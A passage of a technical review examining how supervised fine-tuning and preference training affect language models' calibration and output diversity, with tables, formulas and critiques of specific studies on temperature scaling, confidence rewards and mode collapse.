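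Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference between the datasets to diversity. Alpaca's answers are more similar to one another in meaning, presumably because one model wrote them all from a small set of starting tasks. A model trained on such predictable text could well become overconfident on human writing. This explanation is plausible, but the datasets also differ in other ways, including answer length and style.

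The same researchers found that calibration mostly improved or held steady across pretraining checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open base models, so next-token training isn't harmful in itself. Pretraining uses hugely varied text, whereas the SFT in this experiment repeated a small dataset. SFT on more varied data, or with fewer passes, might do much less damage.

For the reinforcement-learning stage, they trained a reward model on answers ranked by GPT-4, so the preferences came from an AI model. They then ran PPO on the model already fine-tuned on Alpaca. Its expected calibration error (ECE) did not get significantly worse, even after three passes. They conclude that RLHF helps maintain calibration, but this overstates the result, because the model's calibration was already damaged before PPO began.

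It was also a weak test of reinforcement learning. To save computing, Zhu and colleagues used LoRA, which leaves the model's original parameters unchanged. They had already found LoRA greatly limits the loss of calibration in SFT, with changes from one pass to the next often around 0.001. The learning rate for PPO was also about 20 times lower than for SFT with LoRA. Calibration may therefore have fallen no further more because of these settings than because preference training is harmless.

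### The case against preference training

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues at Apple reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025). They studied open-ended questions, for which "Paris" and "It's Paris" should count as the same answer. They drew 50 answers to each question at a temperature of 1 and grouped the ones that meant the same thing. The model's confidence was the share of answers in the largest group, so if 35 of the 50 answers meant Paris, the model was 70% confident in Paris. The model was right if the largest group matched the correct answer.

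The clearest evidence about which stage is to blame comes from three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, a version after SFT, and one after SFT and DPO. The last two are from the Zephyr project, which took its preferences from a stronger AI model rather than from people. The DPO version was badly calibrated, and the other two were better. Both Zephyr models had the same kind of SFT, so comparing them isolates the effect of the preference stage far better than OpenAI's plots do.

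A broader survey in the same paper tests models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whatever their size. Many of the post-trained models were poorly calibrated, most of them overconfident. This supports the Mistral result only weakly, because the models went through different mixtures of SFT, preference training and verifiable-reward RL.

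Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the pattern to whether the training loss is "proper", meaning that a model minimises it by assigning the true probabilities. Pretraining and SFT both use log loss, which is proper. Suppose a model is right on only 60% of the questions where it is 70% confident. It could lower its log loss by making every answer in its largest group less likely. Multiplying those answers' probabilities by 0.64 and rescaling all the probabilities to add up to 1 would lower its confidence to 60%, and the average loss on whether the answer falls in that group would drop from 0.696 to 0.673.

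They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. They then argue that pretraining would already have made any improvement that was easy to learn. This second argument is plausible but not fully proved, and it requires the model to be able to predict roughly how its answers will be distributed before it starts writing.

Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out its steps before answering, breaks that condition because the model often can't predict its answer before working through the steps. Base models that reasoned this way on school mathematics problems were underconfident. If 30 of 50 attempts reach the right answer and the other 20 reach various wrong answers, the most common answer is right but has a confidence of only 60%. A study that let only the post-trained model reason step by step could therefore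 attribute an effect of the prompt to post-training.

RLHF maximises reward, which is not a proper loss for the probabilities of answers. DPO does use a proper loss, the log loss, but it fits the probability that a rater prefers one answer to another, which can be quite different from the probability that the answer is right. The theory therefore removes the reason to expect good calibration after such training, but it doesn't prove that calibration must get worse. Overconfidence in particular is to be expected because optimising for preferences with a small $\beta$ sharpens the model's output distribution.

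### Can both findings be right?

The two experiments differ in almost everything that could matter:

| | Zhu and colleagues | Nakkiran and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | LLaMA-7B | Mistral-7B |
| SFT | Alpaca or OpenAssistant, three passes | Zephyr's SFT |
| Preference training | PPO with LoRA | DPO |
| Source of preferences | GPT-4's rankings | A stronger AI model |
| Questions | Next-token prediction and multiple choice | Open-ended |
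| Confidence | Probability of one token | Share of 50 answers with the same meaning |
| Main damage | SFT | DPO |

The claims about SFT are compatible. A proper loss encourages calibration only on text like the training data, and only while the model's predictions on new text are still improving. Nakkiran and colleagues note that developers of base models watch the loss on held-out text and stop training before it rises. Zhu and colleagues ran SFT repeatedly over a small, narrow dataset and tested the model on quite different material. The damage grew from one pass to the next, as it would with overfitting. InstructGPT's 16 passes could have caused the same damage.

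Differences in how calibration was measured could also explain part of the disagreement. SFT changes how a model words its answers, and a next-token test counts wrong predictions about wording as errors. Grouping answers by meaning removes most of that effect. But SFT also hurt calibration on MMLU, where the model predicts a single letter and wording hardly matters, so the choice of measure can't be the whole explanation.

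The findings on preference training are harder to compare because one comes from PPO and the other from DPO. The simplest explanation for the difference is that the PPO run changed its model too little to visibly harm calibration. Running PPO on the same Alpaca model with all its parameters trainable would test this. If calibration still did not get worse, the algorithm would be the more likely explanation, and the DPO result would be poor evidence about PPO-based RLHF.

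For GPT-4, the preference stage is more likely to be the main cause. OpenAI trained on human rankings with PPO, which presumably changed far more of the model than a light LoRA run would, and the theory predicts that this kind of training pushes probabilities towards the extremes. SFT may well have contributed too, but OpenAI has not published enough about GPT-4's training to say how much. A third calibration plot, for the SFT model on the same questions, would have shown how much each stage contributed.

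## Can lost calibration be recovered, and how well calibrated are today's models?

Much of the calibration that a model loses in post-training can be recovered, at least on multiple-choice questions. Adjusting a single temperature often achieves most of this recovery without reducing accuracy. The confidence that a model states in words is harder to repair, because it depends on what the training rewarded. The calibration of the newest models is mostly unknown, since their developers rarely publish it.

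### Repairing probabilities with one temperature

The simplest repair is to raise the model's temperature. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tried this in a quick experiment at Anthropic, reported in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. A model trained with the same RLHF method that Bai and colleagues used looked very poorly calibrated, but raising its temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the calibration curves on three tests. The paper shows only the curves, so the size of the remaining error is unclear.

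A temperature $T$ divides the logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. The effect is to raise every probability to the power $1/T$ and rescale the results to add up to 1:

$$p_T(y)=\frac{p(y)^{1/T}}{\sum_{y'}p(y')^{1/T}}.$$

If a model gives 95% to one of two answers, its odds are 19 to 1. At a temperature of 2.5 they become $19^{0.4}$, or about 3.2 to 1, which is a probability of 76%. Similarly, 99% becomes 86% and 60% becomes 54%. The model still ranks the same answer first, so its accuracy doesn't change.

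This undoes the damage exactly if training raised all the odds to the same power. But the optimum of the usual training objective multiplies the original odds of two answers by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$, where $\Delta r$ is the difference in their rewards. A temperature $T$ restores the original odds only if

$$\Delta r=\beta\,(T-1)\,\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}.$$

In other words, the reward has to favour each answer in proportion to how strongly the model already favoured it. A bias towards typical text has this form. Rewards for correct answers might come close if the model was already more confident where raters agree more.

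Suppose instead that a model gives its first choice 60% on two sets of questions and is right 60% of the time on both. On the first set, 60% of raters prefer that choice, and on the second, 80% do. With $\beta=0.1$, the optimal odds on the first choice are $1.5\times1.5^{10}$ for the first set and $1.5\times4^{10}$ for the second. A temperature of 11 brings the first set back to 60% but leaves the second at 79%. A temperature of about 35 brings the second back to 60% but pushes the first down to 53%. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive RL might distort calibration in ways that no temperature could fix, and uneven sharpening like this would be such a distortion.

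A high temperature is also useful only for reading the probabilities of a few options, not for generating text. If the right next token has a probability of 99% and 100,000 other tokens share the remaining 1% equally, a temperature of 2.5 lowers the right token's probability to below 1%.

Open-ended answers have no short list of options whose probabilities can be rescaled. Kadavath and colleagues instead showed a model an answer it had written, asked whether the answer was true or false, and measured the probability it gave to "true". With worked examples in the prompt, their 52-billion-parameter base model's probabilities were reasonably well calibrated. Without examples, they were usually close to 50%. The researchers tried this only on base models, so it isn't evidence that RLHF models can judge their own answers.

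### Asking the model how sure it is

Chatbot users usually see only the model's text, so they rely on the confidence it states there. GPT-4's stated confidence was better calibrated than the probabilities it assigned to its answers, and *Just Ask for Calibration* reports the same of other RLHF models. This is probably because the model predicts a number such as "70%" separately from the answer, so training can sharpen the answer's probability without changing the number the model writes afterwards.

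Badly sharpened probabilities are easy to improve on, but stated confidence doesn't always do so. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, say only that it is "sometimes" better calibrated and that it depends on how the question is phrased.

Preference training can also distort stated confidence directly. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked two pairs of models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 after answering common-sense questions. Each pair was an SFT model and the same model after preference training, with PPO in one pair and DPO in the other. The SFT models used a wider range of ratings, while the preference-trained models mostly gave high ones.

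To find out why, they tested the reward models on pairs of answers, one better than the other, with a line such as "Confidence: 9" added to the end of each. Given two copies of the same answer, one with a confidence rating of 7 to 10 and one with a rating of 0 to 3, the reward models consistently scored the more confident copy higher. This happened even with the worse answer of a pair, where low confidence would have been more appropriate. The reward models were also much less reliable at choosing between the two answers when the worse one had the high rating and the better one had the low rating.

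Raters probably didn't teach the reward models this preference directly, because preference datasets rarely contain numerical confidence ratings. The models may have learned that people like assertive answers and extended this to numbers, or they may treat a higher rating as a sign of quality. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, but comparing assertive and hedged wordings of the same answer, with human votes on both, would help.

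### Does the bias reach the language model?

Leng and colleagues ran PPO twice with the same reward model, once on ordinary prompts and once with a request for a confidence rating added to a quarter of the single-turn prompts. If the reward model favours confidence, the second run should make the language model more confident, because its answers include ratings for the reward model to score. The table shows the ECE for Llama3-8B when it answered without writing out its reasoning, along with results for two corrected versions of PPO.

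| Test | SFT | PPO | PPO with confidence requests | PPO-M | PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (school science) | 0.093 | 0.068 | 0.096 | 0.027 | 0.032 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.208 | 0.173 | 0.222 | 0.121 | 0.046 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.461 | 0.425 | 0.548 | 0.399 | 0.349 |
| Professional subjects (MMLU) | 0.431 | 0.408 | 0.495 | 0.385 | 0.332 |
| Object counting | 0.505 | 0.508 | 0.497 | 0.479 | 0.441 |
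| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.895 | 0.839 | 0.803 |

Adding confidence requests raised the ECE on five of the six tests. When a model is overconfident throughout, its ECE is its average confidence minus its accuracy, so adding its ECE to its accuracy gives a rough estimate of its average confidence. On TruthfulQA, the estimate is about 87% for the SFT model, 89% after ordinary PPO, and 99% after PPO with confidence requests. This is the best evidence in the paper that the reward model's bias carries over to the language model.

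The evidence that ordinary PPO harms calibration is much weaker. Llama3-8B's ECE fell on four of the six tests in the table, although Leng and colleagues write that PPO made calibration worse than SFT. The model's stated confidence was already high before PPO, and accuracy then rose more than confidence did. For Mistral-7B, the other model they trained, the changes were small, but calibration mostly got worse.

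### Two ways to correct the reward

PPO-M corrects the reward model by training it further on preference pairs with confidence ratings added. Both the chosen and the rejected answer appear once with a high rating and once with a low one. The reward model is trained to give the chosen answer a higher score with the high rating than with the low one, and to do the reverse for the rejected answer.

PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and changes the score during PPO. The training program removes the confidence rating from the answer, obtains a reward $\hat r$ for the rest, and compares it with a running average $\bar r$ of past rewards. If $s$ is the model's stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, the final reward is

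$$r=\hat r+2\,(\hat r-\bar r)(s-0.5).$$

When the model gives its confidence as 90%, an answer that scores one point above average gets a bonus of 0.8, and an answer that scores one point below average gets a penalty of 0.8.

Both methods lowered the ECE on all six tests in the table, and neither needs the correct answers. Accuracy changed little on most tests, although on the professional subjects it fell from 50.5% to 48.0% with PPO-C. Both methods also kept most of the gain in chat quality from ordinary PPO. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, Llama3-8B scored 10.0 after SFT, 14.6 after ordinary PPO, 14.1 with PPO-M and 13.7 with PPO-C.

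The corrected models are still badly overconfident on hard questions. On GSM8K without written reasoning, the PPO-C model was right about 10% of the time and had an ECE of 0.80. The confidence ratings are also a poor guide to which individual answers are right, which the ECE doesn't measure. Leng and colleagues report the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 50% is no better than a coin toss. On CommonsenseQA, PPO-C lowered the ECE from 0.173 with ordinary PPO to 0.046, mostly because the model learned to state lower confidence, but this chance was 58% with both methods.

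PPO-C's formula may be part of the reason. Because the bonus is linear in the stated confidence $s$, the best choice is 100% when an answer is likely to score above average and 0% when it is likely to score below, even if an honest estimate would be 70%. Scoring above average is also only a proxy for being right, since a reward model can give a high score to a well-written mistake.

### Fine-tuning on questions with known answers

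Developers who have correct answers can train on them directly. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) starts from models already trained with DPO or RLHF, since the earlier versions are often unavailable. Xiao, Hou and colleagues argue that preference collapse carries over to multiple-choice questions, so the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter whether or not that answer is correct.

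Their remedy is fine-tuning on questions and answers from a particular subject, such as medicine. This teaches the model some of what it was wrong about, and it reduces overconfidence in wrong answers much more than it increases overconfidence in right ones. A stronger version also sorts the training questions into bins by the model's confidence, calculates the accuracy in each bin, and adds a calibration term that trains the model's confidence towards that accuracy. These methods reduced the ECE from 0.142–0.201 to 0.024–0.065, depending on the model and how it had been aligned.

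Xiao and colleagues also say that a model can be perfectly calibrated without losing accuracy only up to a certain level of accuracy, above which there is a trade-off between the two. They define this boundary as the highest accuracy that a model can reach with an ECE of zero. But any model could reach an ECE of zero by giving every answer the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy. The boundary is therefore better understood as a practical limit on fine-tuning than as a law, though it is still a concern for developers who keep fine-tuning for higher scores.

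### Using the base model as a guide

If the base model is available and well calibrated, it can be used instead of correct answers to recalibrate the finished model. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) use it to choose the finished model's temperature in *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*. One way is to pick the temperature at which the finished model's probabilities best match the base model's. This works on questions where the two models choose the same answer. Where they disagree, the finished model has often learned something new, and matching would make it underconfident.

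They looked inside the models to see how these two kinds of question differ. A language model processes text through a series of layers, and researchers can read a provisional answer after each one. When the base and finished models agreed on the final answer, their provisional answers were similar throughout, and only the final confidence was inflated. When they disagreed, their provisional answers diverged suddenly at an intermediate layer.

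Their method, Dual-Align, therefore combines two targets, the base model's final confidence and a measure of how evenly the model's support for its answer is spread over the layers after the split. The second target gets more weight on questions where the models diverge more sharply. The result is still a single temperature, so accuracy doesn't change, and the base model isn't needed once the temperature has been chosen.

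On multiple-choice questions, Dual-Align reduced ECE from 0.108 to 0.029 for the post-trained Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.167 to 0.024 for Qwen2.5-14B and from 0.238 to 0.052 for Gemma-3-27B. Matching confidence only on questions where the models agree gave ECEs of 0.078, 0.051 and 0.168, respectively.

Luo and colleagues also report that the best temperature, chosen using the correct answers, gives an ECE of 0.015 for the Llama model and 0.023 for the Qwen model. So Kadavath and colleagues' result still holds for some much newer models, despite their longer and more varied post-training. The result may not hold across subjects, because a temperature chosen on one set of questions can be wrong for another.

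A developer with both sets of weights can also average them, as Lin and colleagues did to reduce forgetting. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2026) used averaging to recover calibration, and some of their averaged models were more accurate than either of the two originals. That's an advantage over adjusting the temperature, which can never correct a wrong answer. But averaging affects everything the model does, so a developer would also have to check that the averaged model still behaves as intended.

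### Rewarding honest confidence

None of these repairs changes what reinforcement learning rewards in the first place, which is the most direct way to improve stated confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to write its reasoning, an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. A program checked the answer, so no human preferences were involved. If $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

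$$R=c-(q-c)^2.$$

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure for probability forecasts. A right answer given with 90% confidence earns 0.99. A wrong answer earns −0.81 at 90% confidence and −0.01 at 10%.

If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the average reward is highest at $q=p$, where it equals $p-p(1-p)=p^2$. This rises with $p$, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating $p$ as its confidence. Average log loss is also lowest at $q=p$, but log loss would not work here. A model with a 50% chance of being right would average $0.5-0.69=-0.19$, but it could get 0 by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence.

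Damani and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, where the model has to combine facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs, so the model could not answer many of the questions with certainty. They compared their reward with the usual one, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

| | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Accuracy on six other tests | ECE on six other tests |
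|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and confidence reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model trained only on correctness gave almost 100% confidence for every answer, and these ratings were no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Prompting it to reason about its uncertainty first lowered the ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the new reward. With the new reward, accuracy was 0.9 points lower and answers averaged 249 tokens instead of 92. Leaving out the written discussion of uncertainty cut the average length to 113 tokens, with an ECE of 0.09.

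Calibration recovers only partly outside the training subject. ECE on the other tests is still high, at 0.21, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other. For a version trained on mathematics, the researchers first fine-tuned the model on 500 examples to improve its reasoning about uncertainty. This produced the best calibration, but accuracy on tests outside mathematics was only 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without the extra step and 47.8% for the base model. The researchers suspect that the fine-tuning caused forgetting.

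A model's calibration can depend on how its confidence is measured. Base models are often well calibrated when researchers measure probabilities or count repeated answers. But when asked to state its confidence, this base model claimed to be about 93% sure and was right 40% of the time. Post-training therefore can't explain all of the overconfidence that models express in words.

### What is known about current models

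Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the technical reports and model cards of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2. All report results on dozens of benchmarks, but none gives a calibration figure. They describe the review as an illustration, not a complete survey. Still, these reports contain nothing like the calibration plots OpenAI published for GPT-4, so readers can't tell from them whether calibration has improved or worsened.

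Publishing calibration scores would take little work. Calculating one requires only the model's confidence in each answer and whether that answer was right, and most benchmarks already grade the answers. Long free-form answers are harder to score because there is no agreed way to define confidence or correctness for them.

The most useful recent measurements come from open models. Luo and colleagues tested three and found an ECE between 0.11 and 0.24 before any correction, so poor calibration didn't end with GPT-4. The largest model had the largest error, but the models came from different companies and had different training, so this doesn't show that error grows with size.

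Some benchmark developers have started to report calibration. The results for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, include models' calibration errors as well as their accuracy. Higher accuracy leaves less room for overconfidence, so a drop in calibration error on this test may mean only that newer models answer more questions correctly.

### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues (2025) blame part of the problem on how benchmarks are graded. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense explain the argument, most benchmarks give zero points for a wrong answer and for "I don't know". A model that has a 20% chance of guessing right earns 0.2 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining. Developers who train and select models for high scores will therefore end up with models that guess. Kalai and colleagues propose penalizing confident errors more than abstentions.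 If a wrong answer lost one point, for example, guessing would raise a model's average score only when its chance of being right was above 50%.

The incentive to guess doesn't depend on human feedback. It also exists in verifiable-reward RL whenever a wrong answer and an abstention both earn zero. Damani and colleagues' model, which was rewarded only for correctness and not trained on human preferences, became almost completely certain of its answers. Human raters could make guessing more or less attractive, depending on whether they check the facts and how they react to "I don't know".

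A model can answer every question and still be well calibrated, provided it says "I'm 20% sure" when it is guessing and about 20% of those guesses are right. Grading explains why models seldom abstain, but it explains overconfident wording only if admitting doubt loses points or earns none. Replacing human preferences with automatic checks would remove the reward model's bias towards confident answers, but training still wouldn't encourage the model to admit doubt unless the new reward also scored the model's stated confidence.

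## How much narrower do outputs become, and at which training stage?

Post-training can remove most of the variety in a model's answers, but the stage that removes it differs between models. When the Allen Institute for AI trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model to reason, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) removed 62% of the variety in meaning, and preference training removed only another 4%. In an older experiment with human preferences, the SFT models still gave varied answers, and RLHF removed most of that variety. The results probably differ because the first stage to push a model towards a narrow set of answers leaves little variety for later stages to remove.

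### How researchers measure variety

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, measure two kinds of diversity. For within-prompt diversity, they sampled 16 answers to each of 500 prompts, scored how much the answers to each prompt differed, and averaged the scores. For across-prompt diversity, they took one answer to each prompt and scored how much those answers differed. A model that always summarises a given article in the same words has no within-prompt diversity, however much its summaries of different articles differ.

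The simplest scores count distinct n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive tokens. Ten copies of a sentence contain no more distinct n-grams than one copy does. Long texts repeat themselves more by chance, so researchers often use an expectation-adjusted version:

$$\mathrm{EAD}_n=\frac{U}{V\left(1-\left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{T}\right)},$$

where $U$ is the number of distinct n-grams, $T$ the total number and $V$ the size of the vocabulary. The denominator is the number of different items to expect in $T$ random draws from the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 50,000, that is about 990 in 1,000 draws and 9,060 in 10,000. The final score is the average for $n$ from 1 to 5.

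Embedding distance can detect, at least roughly, when two differently worded answers mean the same thing, which counting n-grams can't. A separate model turns each answer into a vector, and answers with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The score is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between pairs of answers, so it is 0 for identical answers and close to 1 for unrelated ones. Researchers often call this score semantic diversity.

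The Vendi score converts the same similarities into an effective number of different answers. For $K$ answers, one arranges all the pairwise similarities in a matrix, divides it by $K$, and finds its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$. The score is

$$\mathrm{VS}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i\lambda_i\log\lambda_i\Big).$$

Sixteen identical answers score 1, and sixteen unrelated ones score 16. Two unrelated groups of eight identical answers score 2. If the groups contain fourteen and two answers instead, the score is 1.46, because the rarer answer counts for less. The score can also be low when no two answers are the same. If every pair of the sixteen answers is an embedding distance of 0.12 apart, the score is about 1.9.

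### A test with human preferences

Kirk and colleagues ran the first careful comparison of SFT and RLHF on these measures. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries, trained a reward model on about 64,000 comparisons by human annotators, and then ran PPO with a $\beta$ of 0.05. They also tested best-of-16 sampling, which generates 16 summaries with the SFT model and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. This uses the reward model without further training the language model, so it helps separate the effect of selecting by reward from that of PPO.

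With GPT-4 as the judge, best-of-16 produced the best summaries, followed by RLHF and then SFT. The order was the same for Reddit posts and for news articles, which the models had not been trained to summarise. Switching to news lowered all three methods' results by about the same amount, so RLHF transferred no better than the others. RLHF did transfer better in a second comparison, which used public models trained to follow instructions, where its lead over SFT grew on requests that contained several steps.

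The RLHF summaries were also much more alike. Kirk and colleagues show this for LLaMA in graphs, and they print figures for OPT, an older family of open models that they trained on parts of the same data:

| OPT model | Distinct n-grams within a prompt: SFT | RLHF | Embedding distance within a prompt: SFT | RLHF | Embedding distance across prompts: SFT | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.81 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
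| 1.3 billion | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| 6.7 billion | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The largest model's n-gram score of 0.07 is close to the minimum. Sixteen copies of one summary would score roughly 1/16, or 0.06, so this model must have written nearly the same summary every time. The embedding distance fell by 87%.

The evidence for narrowing across prompts is much weaker. LLaMA's across-prompt diversity fell slightly after RLHF, which Kirk and colleagues interpret as a drift towards one style regardless of input. In OPT, however, the drop in embedding distance disappeared at 6.7 billion parameters. With LLaMA, best-of-16 summaries were about as varied across prompts as the SFT model's, or more so, in both wording and meaning. Selecting for high reward therefore doesn't explain the small drop after PPO on its own.

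When Kirk and colleagues strengthened the KL penalty by raising its coefficient $\beta$ in steps from 0.01 to 1, within-prompt diversity fell. A stronger penalty should increase diversity at the optimum of the training objective, but the runs had presumably stopped some way from it.

These results all come from short summaries. In the instruction-following models, Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference in diversity between SFT and RLHF. They suspect that the diversity measures work badly on long answers, and RLHF models tend to write longer ones. They may be right, but the effect of RLHF on the diversity of chat-style answers is still unknown. They also didn't test the base models, so their figures can't show how much variety SFT had already removed.

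*Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) tracks each step of post-training and separates variety in next-token predictions from variety in finished outputs. SFT and reward-based training affected the two differently, which is possible because a model can spread its probability over many next words and still keep writing the same story.

### Three training routes from one base model

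Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, cite work that attributes the loss of variety to different training stages: SFT in reasoning tasks, DPO in storytelling, and the reward stage in creative tasks. They suspected that the training data mattered more than the method, and tested this using Olmo 3's published checkpoints.

The 13 models compared each have 7 billion parameters and descend from the same base model. The Think models went through SFT on reasoning written by two AI models, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. The Instruct models went through the same three stages, but their SFT data came from a wider range of sources and contained no reasoning traces. The six RL-Zero models skipped SFT and DPO and went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

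Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, code, stories and questions on contested topics. They removed the reasoning and compared only the final answers. The table shows how much embedding distance each stage removed or added, as a percentage of the base model's:

| Task | Think: SFT | DPO | RL | Instruct: SFT | DPO | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
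| News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | −70 | −8 | +11 | −20 | −53 | −1 |
| Predicting a program's output (CRUXEval) | −60 | −8 | +6 | −9 | −63 | −3 |
| Algebra (MATH) | −63 | +5 | +1 | −10 | −42 | −9 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | −64 | −6 | 0 | −39 | +21 | −37 |
| Stories (WritingPrompts) | −56 | −6 | −1 | −49 | −9 | −4 |
| Contested topics (PRISM) | −75 | −3 | +1 | −65 | −11 | −1 |
| Average of all 15 tasks | −62 | −4 | +4 | −38 | −23 | −5 |

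The Think and Instruct models ended with similar shares of the base model's semantic diversity, 38% and 34% respectively. Most of the Think model's loss came at SFT, while the Instruct model also lost a good deal at DPO.

The 38% loss in the Instruct column is a net figure, because Instruct SFT started from the Think model after its own SFT, when 62% of the base model's diversity was already gone. The second round of SFT raised diversity from 38% to 62% of the base level. So SFT can also increase diversity, at least in a model whose outputs have already narrowed. Karouzos and colleagues credit the broader mix of sources. That is plausible, since answers from two related teachers give a model little variety to match. But the two datasets also differ in their tasks and format, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the number of teachers.

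Percentages of the base model's diversity also understate DPO's effect on the Think model, which had less diversity left when DPO began. The Think model had 38% of the base model's diversity at that point and lost 4 percentage points, or about 11% of what remained. The Instruct model had 62% and lost 23 points, or 37% of what remained. Relative to the diversity remaining before DPO, the loss was about three times as large in the Instruct model as in the Think model, compared with about six times as large in percentage points.

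These averages combine tasks with very different results. In the Instruct model, DPO caused most of the loss of diversity in news summaries, algebra and predicting a program's output. For stories and contested topics, where people are most likely to want variety, most of the loss came during SFT in both models.

### What the drop in diversity consists of

The base model's 16 answers had an average Vendi score of about 3.4, compared with about 1.8 for the two finished models. Variety in wording did not fall along with variety in meaning. The Think model's n-gram score rose from 0.43 to 0.58 on average, although it fell on five tasks, four of them in mathematics or coding. For stories, the n-gram score rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

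Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the finished models express the same content in varied words. But the n-gram score also falls when a text repeats itself, and base models often get stuck repeating themselves when they write at length. The score of 0.23 on long stories looks like a result of such repetition, so the rise to 0.80 probably comes partly from less repetition within each story.

Sampling temperature accounts for little of the change. All the models ran at 0.6, below the 1.0 recommended for the base model, and the lower temperature reduced the base model's embedding distance by only 11%.

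The written reasoning doesn't seem to be responsible either. Karouzos and colleagues made the Think models skip it by starting each answer with an empty reasoning section. They report that diversity did not recover on any task, apart from a small rise in stories, but summarization is a clear exception in their own scores. For summaries of Reddit posts, embedding distance doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353, and it rose a good deal in both sets of news summaries too. The summaries also got much worse, so some of the added variety may be bad writing. On the other 12 tasks, the average embedding distance was 0.118 with or without reasoning, which supports their main conclusion that the narrowing is in the model's parameters.

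RL-Zero kept 93% of the base model's semantic diversity, but most of these models had changed much less than the Think model. They answered 50% to 61% of GSM8K questions correctly on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the Think model. One model that its developers trained for longer on code is more informative because its accuracy on HumanEval, the Python test, rose from 1.6% to 66.5%. The embedding distance between its answers also rose slightly, from 0.411 to 0.439. Reinforcement learning can therefore greatly improve a skill without making outputs narrower overall, as one would expect when every correct answer earns the same reward.

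### Did the models lose good answers or bad ones?

Some of the base model's variety consists of mistakes, because there are many ways to get a problem wrong. If post-training removes only the mistakes, diversity falls and nobody has lost anything. To separate the two effects, Karouzos and colleagues measured embedding distance twice on six tasks with checkable answers, once for all the answers ($D_a$) and once for the correct ones ($D_c$). The share of the loss that is true narrowing is then

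$$\frac{D_c^{\text{base}}-D_c^{\text{final}}}{D_a^{\text{base}}-D_a^{\text{final}}}.$$

They say that 83% of the drop on IFEval, the test of exact instructions, is true narrowing, compared with 38% on MBPP, a Python test, and less than 10% on HumanEval. The scores they print give different figures for the finished Instruct model:

| Task | All answers: base | Instruct | Correct answers: base | Instruct | True narrowing |
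|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.349 | 0.154 | 0.333 | 0.155 | 91% |
| Algebra | 0.146 | 0.057 | 0.119 | 0.057 | 70% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 | 0.078 | 0.135 | 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP | 0.291 | 0.069 | 0.196 | 0.058 | 62% |
| Geometry | 0.198 | 0.101 | 0.145 | 0.087 | 60% |
| HumanEval | 0.411 | 0.093 | 0.123 | 0.091 | 10% |

The Think model's printed scores imply that true narrowing accounts for 95% of the diversity loss on IFEval and 65% on MBPP. The paper reports 38% for MBPP and doesn't explain the difference. That figure may instead be the share due to removed errors, which would leave 62% for true narrowing. On the printed scores, true narrowing accounts for most of the loss on every task except HumanEval.

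Another measure supports the higher figure for MBPP. Karouzos and colleagues broke correct programs into their syntactic parts and scored each pair from 0 to 1, with higher scores for fewer shared parts. The score fell from 0.93 in the base model to 0.59 in the Think model, so the correct programs had become more alike in structure.

The HumanEval result is less reliable because the measure needs at least two correct answers to a problem, and only 18% of the base model's answers were correct. The base model's score therefore covers only the problems it solved at least twice, while the finished model's score also includes many harder ones. The other tasks have the same mismatch to a smaller degree.

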